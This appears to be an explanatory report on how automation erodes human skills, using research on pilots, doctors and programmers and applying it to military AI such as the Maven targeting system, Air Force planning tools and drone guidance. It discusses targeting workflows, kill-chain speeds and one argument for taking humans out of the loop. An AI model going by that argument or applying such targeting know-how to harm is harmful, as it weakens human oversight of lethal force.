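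A few studies concern weapons directly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites research finding that the skills needed to operate a tank's gunner position or missile launcher declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which people learned to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun. Those who kept practising after first getting it right forgot less, a benefit that a unit loses if it stops training as soon as its crews pass the test.

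Almost all this research concerns people who stopped using a skill altogether. An operator with an automated system still watches the machine do the task, which might count as practice. Volz and Dorneich (2020), in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, tested whether it does. Their participants planned a flight by hand, completed three practice trials and then planned another flight by hand, with two weeks between trials. One group practised by hand, another used automation every time and the third alternated. Performance fell most in the automation group, which also had the highest workload, and least in the group that practised by hand.

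This is the most direct evidence that using an automated aid is a poor substitute for doing the work. By the last trial, the automation group had not planned a flight by hand for eight weeks, compared with two weeks for the manual group. Volz and Dorneich had no group that did no flight planning for eight weeks, so they could not tell whether working with the automation preserved any skill. For weapon crews, the result applies best to calculation and planning, since flight planning involves no enemy and little time pressure.

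### Why a better aid can leave a weaker crew

Commanders could keep their crews in practice, but they have less reason to do so as automation improves. Gan and Gan (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping them skilled.

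The model measures how well someone can tell errors from correct work by a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"), which is separate from the d used for skill loss:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work wrongly flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.645. Using the false alarms as well as the catches prevents someone from getting a good score by flagging everything. The model then adds up the sources of information:

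d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people could detect without special training, at 0.25. They compare organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each organisation allows 5 per cent false alarms, and its checker works for a long time before it fails.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to d′² | 2.25 | 16 |
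| Human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker working, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09. Subtracting 1.645 for the false-alarm limit leaves 2.45, which corresponds to catching 99.3 per cent of errors. When that checker fails, d′² falls to 0.73, and the same steps give a d′ of 0.85 and a detection rate of 21.5 per cent.

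The organisation lets skill fall so far because extra skill makes little difference while the strong checker works. Training that raised skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would improve detection by about 0.2 percentage points with the strong checker, about 10 points with the weak checker, and almost 16 points with no checker. But the 16-point gain would come only during failures, which the organisation expects to be uncommon.

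Nobody in this example is careless. The organisation with the stronger checker foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every error. Over a long period it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weaker checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent. A commander who looks only at average results would choose the stronger checker and might not notice that the organisation does worse during failures.

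All these figures come from a simulation with invented settings, so they show how such a decline could happen, not that it has. The result also depends on the checker replacing human skill. Some tools are more useful to an expert than to a beginner, and an organisation with such a tool may have good reason to keep training its people.

Gan and Gan also assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. In war, the enemy may cause the failure while attacking, as the bombers in the Sky Shield exercises did by dropping chaff. Gan and Gan acknowledge that if errors are more frequent during failures, an organisation that plans on equal rates will keep too little skill in reserve.

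A crew can partly compensate by being more suspicious. If the organisation with the stronger checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of correct work instead of 5 per cent, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. But for an air defence crew looking for friendly aircraft among supposed missiles, a false alarm means holding fire against a real missile, and the crew may not be able to tolerate four times as many.

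### Training that arrives too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people after the automation fails. Gan and Gan show why this may not be enough. Suppose a crew needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10 per cent of its skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A crew that starts with exactly 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To have at least 1 left after three periods of loss, it must start with

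1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the automation fails, the crew therefore needs about 37 per cent more skill than the task requires. If training took 12 periods, it would need 1 / 0.9¹¹, or about 3.2, times the required skill. The crew needs less if trained replacements are already on their way, or if working by hand during the failure restores its skill.

Gan and Gan chose the 10 per cent loss only for illustration and did not specify the length of a period. If a period is a month, the rate is roughly in line with the 2025 review, in which accuracy took an average of 6.5 months to halve. Assuming the same percentage loss every month, that is about 10 per cent a month. The comparison is only rough because the two measures of skill differ. For weapon crews, training time may matter more than the exact rate of loss, since Hawley estimates that a Patriot operator needs years to become competent.

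### Airline pilots without their automation

Much of the evidence on automation and skill comes from airline pilots, partly because researchers can safely switch off the automation in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off.

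The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. They missed 5 of 48 altitude targets while descending towards the airport on basic instruments, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the manual conditions.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. They had to find their way by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most remembered how to use the equipment but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next.

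The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

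These results fit Bainbridge's argument and the finding by Arthur and colleagues that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. Some pilots may never have been very good at diagnosing instrument faults.

Inattention is another possible explanation. About every two minutes the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, so mind-wandering accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. But they may just have been less attentive in the simulator that day.

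Larger studies link manual flying skill to recent practice. Gan and Gan cite 2010 simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues in which airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school.

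This is good evidence that long experience alone does not protect a skill. It is weaker evidence about automation, because long-haul pilots use automation heavily but also make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. The pilots were also not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

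Pilots may not notice that their manual skills are weak. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On average, they believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre. There were no earlier tests for comparison, so the results again show weak skill but not how much the pilots had lost. If weapon operators are equally overconfident, a commander cannot judge their readiness by asking them.

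### Where pilots showed little difference

Some research has found less decline than the theory might suggest. Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared reports of unstable landing approaches flown by hand and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional aircraft and pilots of aircraft with advanced cockpits. However, the reports were voluntary, and a pilot who lands safely after a clumsy approach may not send one in, so they are a less sensitive measure than a simulator test.

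*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown the aircraft type 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown it 12 to 24 months earlier. The pilots away longest appeared to collect and combine information, and to make estimates, slightly less often. Planning and communication held up better. Half of all the pilots had difficulty entering or checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, but this was unrelated to how long they had been away.

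With only eight pilots in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pilots may also have had difficulty with holding patterns for another reason, such as that pilots now seldom fly them.

Pilots seemed most likely to forget how the automation itself works, including how the flight computer and autopilot work together. They remembered the basic principles of flight controls and engines better. This matters for weapon crews because the Patriot soldiers interviewed in 2019 considered an incomplete understanding of their system the most harmful problem they faced. An operator may need regular practice with the automation as well as without it.

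In other respects, pilots are better placed than air defence crews to keep their skills. Pilots operate their aircraft for real on every flight, while an air defence crew may go years without a real engagement. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had also learned to fly by hand very thoroughly, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines reduced that early training. Patriot crews have had much less thorough training, and a crew that never learned a skill well is unlikely to keep it as those pilots kept their hand-eye skills.

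### Doctors who had worked with AI

Colonoscopy is a closer comparison for people who search images. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. Gan and Gan report that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

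The study was observational, and the patients examined after the change may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If the software did cause the fall, it is unlikely to be because the doctors had never developed the skill, since they were experienced. They may have lost some ability to recognise adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the software to mark them and searched less carefully when it was off. Three months seems a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. Retesting the doctors on recorded images, without AI or time pressure, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

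An analyst who scans drone video for vehicles does similar work, and might search less carefully after months of seeing software draw boxes around them. The result applies less well to a missile crew whose console shows only symbols, because the crew has no image to search. Doctors also find adenomas in about a quarter of examinations, so they get plenty of practice at recognising them, whereas an operator who encounters one misidentified aircraft in 50 shifts has little such practice to lose.

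### Programmers who learned with AI

Unlike the doctors, who already knew their job, the people Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied were still learning. In their experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers had to complete tasks with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. The researchers randomly assigned some to work with an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

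Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but it concerns a skill that participants had not yet acquired. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code for them.

The experiment covered one short session followed immediately by a quiz. It doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up or fallen further behind after a few weeks of ordinary work. Gan and Gan note that it also doesn't measure long-term decline in a checking task. Among weapon crews, the experiment is most relevant to recruits who train with the software from the first day.

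*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and warns that users may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts. In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former Pentagon official worries that future intelligence analysts will have used AI at every stage of their education. These concerns are reasonable, but both pieces rely on other people's measurements, and neither tests analysts or weapon crews.

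### Star sights and steering at sea

Navies have dealt with the same problem in navigation. A sailor with a sextant can work out a ship's position by measuring how high the sun or stars are above the horizon. Satellite navigation is quicker and far more accurate, and the US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system.

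The academy had never taught the skill to officers who graduated in between, so most of them had not lost it. Older officers may have lost it through disuse. The decision shows that the Navy considered a lack of unaided navigators a risk, but a change in the curriculum doesn't measure how well anyone could navigate before or after it. A short course also doesn't guarantee that an officer will still be able to use a sextant years later. Judging by the evidence on cognitive skills, someone who never takes another star sight will probably forget much of the calculation.

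The case also shows how slowly an institution can recover a lost skill. Academy students normally take four years to graduate, so even a quick decision to restore a subject reaches the fleet slowly. Weapon crews usually train for much less time, but an army that has stopped teaching a skill may first have to find instructors who still have it.

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain is sometimes cited as an example of sailors losing basic seamanship to automation. On 21 August 2017 the ship was entering the busy waters near Singapore when the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the speed at the same time. He ordered another sailor to take over the speed control at the next console. While making the change on a touchscreen, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, though it still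 worked from the other console.

When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at that console reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts because their controls were not linked. This made the ship turn faster to the left and cross in front of a tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision, which happened about three minutes after steering control moved.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. The Navy found that they had not had enough training on the McCain's, so their problem was mainly that they had never developed the skill.

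The equipment's design also contributed. The steering system was in a backup mode that let one console take control without the other giving it up, and the crew did not realise what had happened. Even good ship handlers could have lost time working out which console had control. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation erodes old skills, but it is relevant to weapon crews who must take over unfamiliar equipment in an emergency. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which let sailors see and feel the throttle setting.

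## AI targeting software, staff tools and drones: the skills they replace and create

Armed forces now use AI to find targets, draft plans and steer drones. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another. This is true of criticisms about de-skilling, because each kind of system takes over different work. The table below compares four kinds. Language models are programs such as ChatGPT that read and write text. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to its target.

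| | Targeting software | Language models in planning staffs | Automatic drone landing | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task before | Search images and copy findings between systems | Gather facts and draft plans by hand | Land the aircraft by remote control | Steer the drone into the target |
| Task now | Check what the software marks and ranks | Question drafts and choose between them | Order a landing and watch it | Pick the target and hand over |
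| Skill that gets less practice | Finding things in raw imagery | Building a plan from nothing | Landing by hand | Steering the last few hundred metres |
| New skill | Knowing when the software or its data may be wrong | Finding where a tidy plan breaks | Checking the set-up and calling off a bad approach | Judging whether the drone has locked onto the right object |
| If the system fails | Too few people remain to do the work by hand | The staff follow a flawed plan, or a small staff has to plan alone | Backup equipment has to land the aircraft | The drone misses or hits the wrong object |

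### From sensor data to a strike

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018, and the software company Palantir became the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps in an attack. Data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources appear on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. For a confirmed target, the software lists the aircraft and weapons that could attack it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A person chooses one, and once the chain of command approves, an operator sends the order from the same screen and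 watches the result through the same sensors. Anthropic's language model Claude has let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

Before Maven, staff did this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved each detection between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. They also had far more images than they could look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites.

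*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, provides the best-known figure for how much Maven reduces staffing. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough, because the corps was firing at practice targets and the earlier cell was fighting a war. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, repeated the figure in 2026 but based it on the same exercises.

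*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official on Maven's speed. The official said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Army leaders hoped that units with Maven would eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target.

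The United States relied on Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The average of about 340 a day was far below 5,000, so finding targets probably did not limit the campaign. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

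These figures do not measure how often Maven was right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed earlier American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise may not be due to Maven.

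### What Maven's users practise, and how it can fail

Losing the skill of searching an image matters more than losing the skill of copying data between eight systems. An analyst who checks yellow boxes all day gets a lot of practice at rejecting false detections but very little at finding objects the software missed. In earlier tests, the corps's analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, so the analysts' skill was worth keeping. The software has since improved, so it misses fewer objects and analysts get even less practice at finding them.

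Analysts may also have no chance to use the skill if the software filters out an object before anyone sees it, like the parked ambulance in the earlier example. Talbert (2026) adds in *The Triage Trap* that whatever a model puts forward tends to become the decision.

Some errors begin in the data. Early in the war, an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The Bulgarian news report *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, from Money.bg, says the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people who knew the Pentagon's preliminary findings. Public satellite images show the school had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017.

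*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But old coordinates can mislead a targeting cell with or without AI, so the strike is not in itself evidence against Maven or of lost skill. Someone who looked at a recent image might well have noticed the school. Such a check requires time and a rule that somebody must do it, more than rare expertise.

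If Maven stops working altogether, the small staff becomes a problem even if nobody has lost any skill. Suppose 20 people with the software do as much as 2,000 people without it, and that output by hand is proportional to the number of people. The 20 can then do

20 / 2,000 = 1 per cent

of their usual work by hand. Refresher training might double that to 2 per cent, but it cannot stand in for 1,980 missing colleagues.

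The failure can also happen without enemy action. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had depended on one AI supplier for classified work and could not easily switch to another.

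### The Air Force's planning experiments

Planning staffs prepare several possible plans, or "courses of action", for a commander to choose from. A plan might specify which aircraft will strike which targets, with what weapons and by what route. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software teams took about two weeks to build tools to help with such decisions. Some of the tools may not have been language models, but they did work that staffs now also give to language models.

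*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) covers the first two experiments. The Air Force published its own results for the second in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and for the third in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | People working by hand | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
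| DASH-1 | No time given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Workable plans: 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

In DASH-2 the tools were about 400 times faster than people, but a general on the programme said their mistakes were subtle. A plan might use a sensor that did not suit the weather, and catching that takes someone who knows sensors. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A planner checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would need 100 hours. The Air Force mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid.

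The 97 per cent in DASH-3 calls for some caution because it is the best tool's result, from a field of seven teams, while the 48 per cent describes people's performance in general. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the data beforehand. Organisers also had to introduce bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. One participating officer described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not to use as they stood.

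Even so, fewer than half of the people's plans would have worked. Dependence on AI is unlikely to be the reason, since the Air Force was only beginning to test such tools. Nineteen minutes may have been too short for a hard planning problem. A commander who worries that staff will lose the skill of planning by hand should first find out how well they could do it before they used AI.

### What happened in the wargames

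The US Army War College saw officers rely on a flawed AI plan during a Pacific wargame in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) recounts that the players asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team based its thinking on it.

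About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan would not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This looks like deference rather than lost skill, because the team did find the flaw. The players might have found it sooner if they had written down their own limits before asking for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they turn to AI.

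In another exercise that month, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot suggest unprecedented possibilities. One exercise is too little evidence for that, especially since the students also missed Taiwan and GPT-4o was much weaker than the models of late 2026. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

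### Planning with Claude in Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, describes asking Claude, through Maven, to help define the headquarters' purpose (Denzel, 2026, *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*). Each draft was neat and persuasive but made one of the command's roles fit by distorting another.

The planners then compared where the drafts failed. They advised the commander to accept that the headquarters had three separate roles and to stop looking for a single description. The AI had made it easy to try many descriptions, so the planners spent their effort on finding the weak points. That demanding skill depends on knowing the command well enough to recognise a distortion.

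Denzel worries about staffs that stop at the first neat draft. A plan that gives every objective equal weight can look complete even though nobody has decided what to sacrifice if resources run short. He thinks the slowness of writing plans by hand forced planners to dwell on such choices.

A staff that uses AI well may also shrink. Richards and Arrington see advantages in a smaller headquarters, which is easier to move and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. But they warn that spare people help keep a headquarters working when the network goes down or a section chief is lost in a crisis. As with Maven, a shortage of people could do damage well before anyone's skills faded.

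### Landing a Gray Eagle and a Predator

US Air Force pilots landed the Predator drone by hand, using a control stick and the view from a camera in its nose. The Army's closely related Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, and enlisted soldiers direct it with a keyboard and mouse.

Delay makes landing by remote control difficult. Under the crossover model, a total delay of 0.2 seconds limits the strength of a pilot's corrections to about 7.9 radians per second. If a satellite link raises the delay to 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to about 1, which is too weak for an aircraft close to the ground. The Air Force therefore stationed crews near the runway to take off and land over a direct radio link, while distant crews flew the rest of the flight.

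An automatic landing system closes the feedback loop on or near the aircraft, so the satellite delay no longer matters. A Gray Eagle operator gives the order to land, checks that the aircraft has the right settings and watches for a reason to call off the approach. Operators who have flown only the Gray Eagle never learned to land by hand, so they have not lost that skill.

That gap seems acceptable because a runway stays in place, engineers can test the system over thousands of landings, and they can install backup equipment for when part of it fails. The Air Force later gave its larger Reaper drone automatic take-off and landing too. Identifying a target differs from landing because the enemy can change what a target looks like.

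### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target and the drone continues towards it even if jamming breaks the radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300.

Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If p is that share, the average number of drones launched for each one that arrives is

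n = 1 / p

which falls from between 5 and 10 to about 1.3 or 1.4. Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module. At 15 per cent, each arrival costs $500 / 0.15, or about $3,300. With the module and a rate of 75 per cent, it costs $800 / 0.75, or about $1,070. Reaching the target is not the same as destroying it, though, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise.

In the last few hundred metres, the module largely replaces a radio link rather than a pilot's skill, because an expert pilot can do no more than a beginner once jamming has cut the signal. Practice at steering by hand helps only when the link still works or when the drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. Ukrainian forces increasingly use these cable-guided drones, so many pilots still get that practice.

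Guidance may make beginners useful sooner, but they still need training. Ukrainian schools teach the basics of FPV flying in weeks, and a pilot with a guidance module still has to find the enemy, get within range and choose the target. Steckler writes that most FPV drones are only as effective as the person flying them, and that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one pilot.

The pilot also has to know what the software gets wrong. The best image-recognition models that fit on a drone's small computer perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and telling a working tank from a wreck is still hard for them. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood decoys, and American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. If the pilot marks a decoy as the target, the drone will fly to it.

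### The argument over judgement

Emelia Probasco, who wrote the 2024 study of Maven's success, also worries about its effects. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces her August 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs on how the Pentagon's growing use of more capable AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgement. Senior officers risk losing that judgement, and some junior officers may never develop it if AI enters their training early.

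Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar case in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, drawing on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that this intuition develops through practice, and that officers who defer to AI get less practice. They also worry that if everyone relies on the same models, an army will have fewer people who think differently enough to notice what the models miss. Their argument is theoretical, but its claim about practice agrees with the research on how skills fade.

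Easier tools let more people do the job. According to an Air Force account of the first DASH experiment, reposted by MilitarySpot, the tools needed minimal training. The Army can also use soldiers who have never trained as pilots to operate the Gray Eagle. This helps because an army at war may lose experts faster than it can train them. But the tools add people who can do the job while the system is running, and many of them will have few skills to rely on when it stops.

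Others doubt that all the old skills are worth keeping. Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and largely keep the part that coordinates that information and takes responsibility for it. Much of the work of producing information goes into the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated assessment of its subject, such as fuel or enemy strength.

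For some tasks they are surely right, because retyping coordinates does not make anyone a better commander. The running estimate is harder to judge. A junior officer who calculates every day how far the fuel will go may be learning to recognise a plan that cannot work. If software does this instead, the army saves the officer's time now but may have fewer people able to challenge the software in ten years. Richards and Arrington propose testing smaller staffs in one headquarters first. That test could help settle the question if the Pentagon also tracked what the junior officers learned.

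James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College makes the most radical argument, which is based on speed. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. Commanders would write out their intentions in advance, perhaps in tens of thousands of pages, and the machines would follow them in battle.

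The war with Iran does not settle this. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Faster targeting clearly did not guarantee success, but Iran had no comparable system, so the war did not test two AI-run forces against each other. Lacey's argument is also strongest for battles between machines, where a delay of seconds could matter, and has little bearing on a strike against a building that could be hit a day later.

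Lacey's own conclusion gives the critics some support. He wants military education to give officers a deeper understanding of war than any previous staff had, because they will have to foresee all the information the machines will need. The decisive battles will also be over before anyone can learn from them. But people remember little of what they learn only in a classroom, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, so these officers would need a lot of practice in planning and simulated battles.

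War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* takes a position between these views. It accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed, but argues that allied governments should decide now which judgements must remain human. Armies would then also know which skills they have to maintain.

### What researchers have measured in military users

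None of the experiments, wargames or wartime figures described here measures loss of skill among military users of AI, because none compares the same people's unaided performance before and after a period of using it. DASH compared people with software, the War College observed a team deferring to a bad plan, and the figures from Iran are counts of targets.

Armed forces may not be collecting the data either. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat suggested that the urgency of deployment might explain the lack of monitoring. The article also describes evidence of deference from outside the military. In research at the Wharton business school, people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

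The claim that Maven's users or staff planners lose skills is therefore an inference, mainly from studies of pilots, doctors and programmers. The inference is reasonable for image analysts, whose work resembles the doctors', but weaker for commanders' judgement, which has no standard measure.

The Air Force already has a planning task, a method for scoring it and a result for people working by hand. It could randomly assign some planners to use the tools for a year while others kept planning by hand, then give both groups new problems without the tools. If the groups started out equal and the tool users then did worse than the others, that would be direct evidence that they had lost skill. To learn whether the tools also keep people from developing the skill in the first place, the Air Force would need to test recruits who had trained with them from their first day.

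## Whether automation weakens moral judgement in war

Some philosophers think automation endangers moral judgement more than it endangers any technical skill. They call this danger moral de-skilling, meaning that people become worse at moral judgement through lack of practice. It would be harder to detect than a decline in planning skill, because the Air Force can score a plan but there is no agreed way to score moral judgement.

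*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) recounts how an American sniper team was watching the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2004 when a girl of five or six came up the trail with a couple of goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters. One of the soldiers, Paul Scharre, later wrote that the laws of war made her a combatant and therefore a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

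### Vallor's argument from practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as honesty and courage by habit. A moral skill is the practical knowledge involved, such as knowing whom to tell the truth, when and how. A virtuous person also uses that knowledge reliably and for the right reasons. Since nobody can have the virtue without the skill, losing the skill would be enough to endanger the virtue. Her argument about war has roughly four premises:

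1. People learn to judge the use of force by doing it repeatedly in real situations, with good examples to follow and correction when they go wrong.
2. Automation takes over these judgements, or leaves a person only a quick approval or veto.
3. Nothing else that soldiers do gives them equivalent practice.
4. Armed forces will still need people who can judge well, including those who supervise the machines.

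If all four are true, automation will leave armed forces short of a skill they need. Suppose software detects an intrusion into a government network and an officer must decide whether to approve a counter-attack. To overrule the software well, she needs experience of making such decisions. Much like Bainbridge's plant operators, she has had little chance to gain it, because the software has been making the decisions for years.

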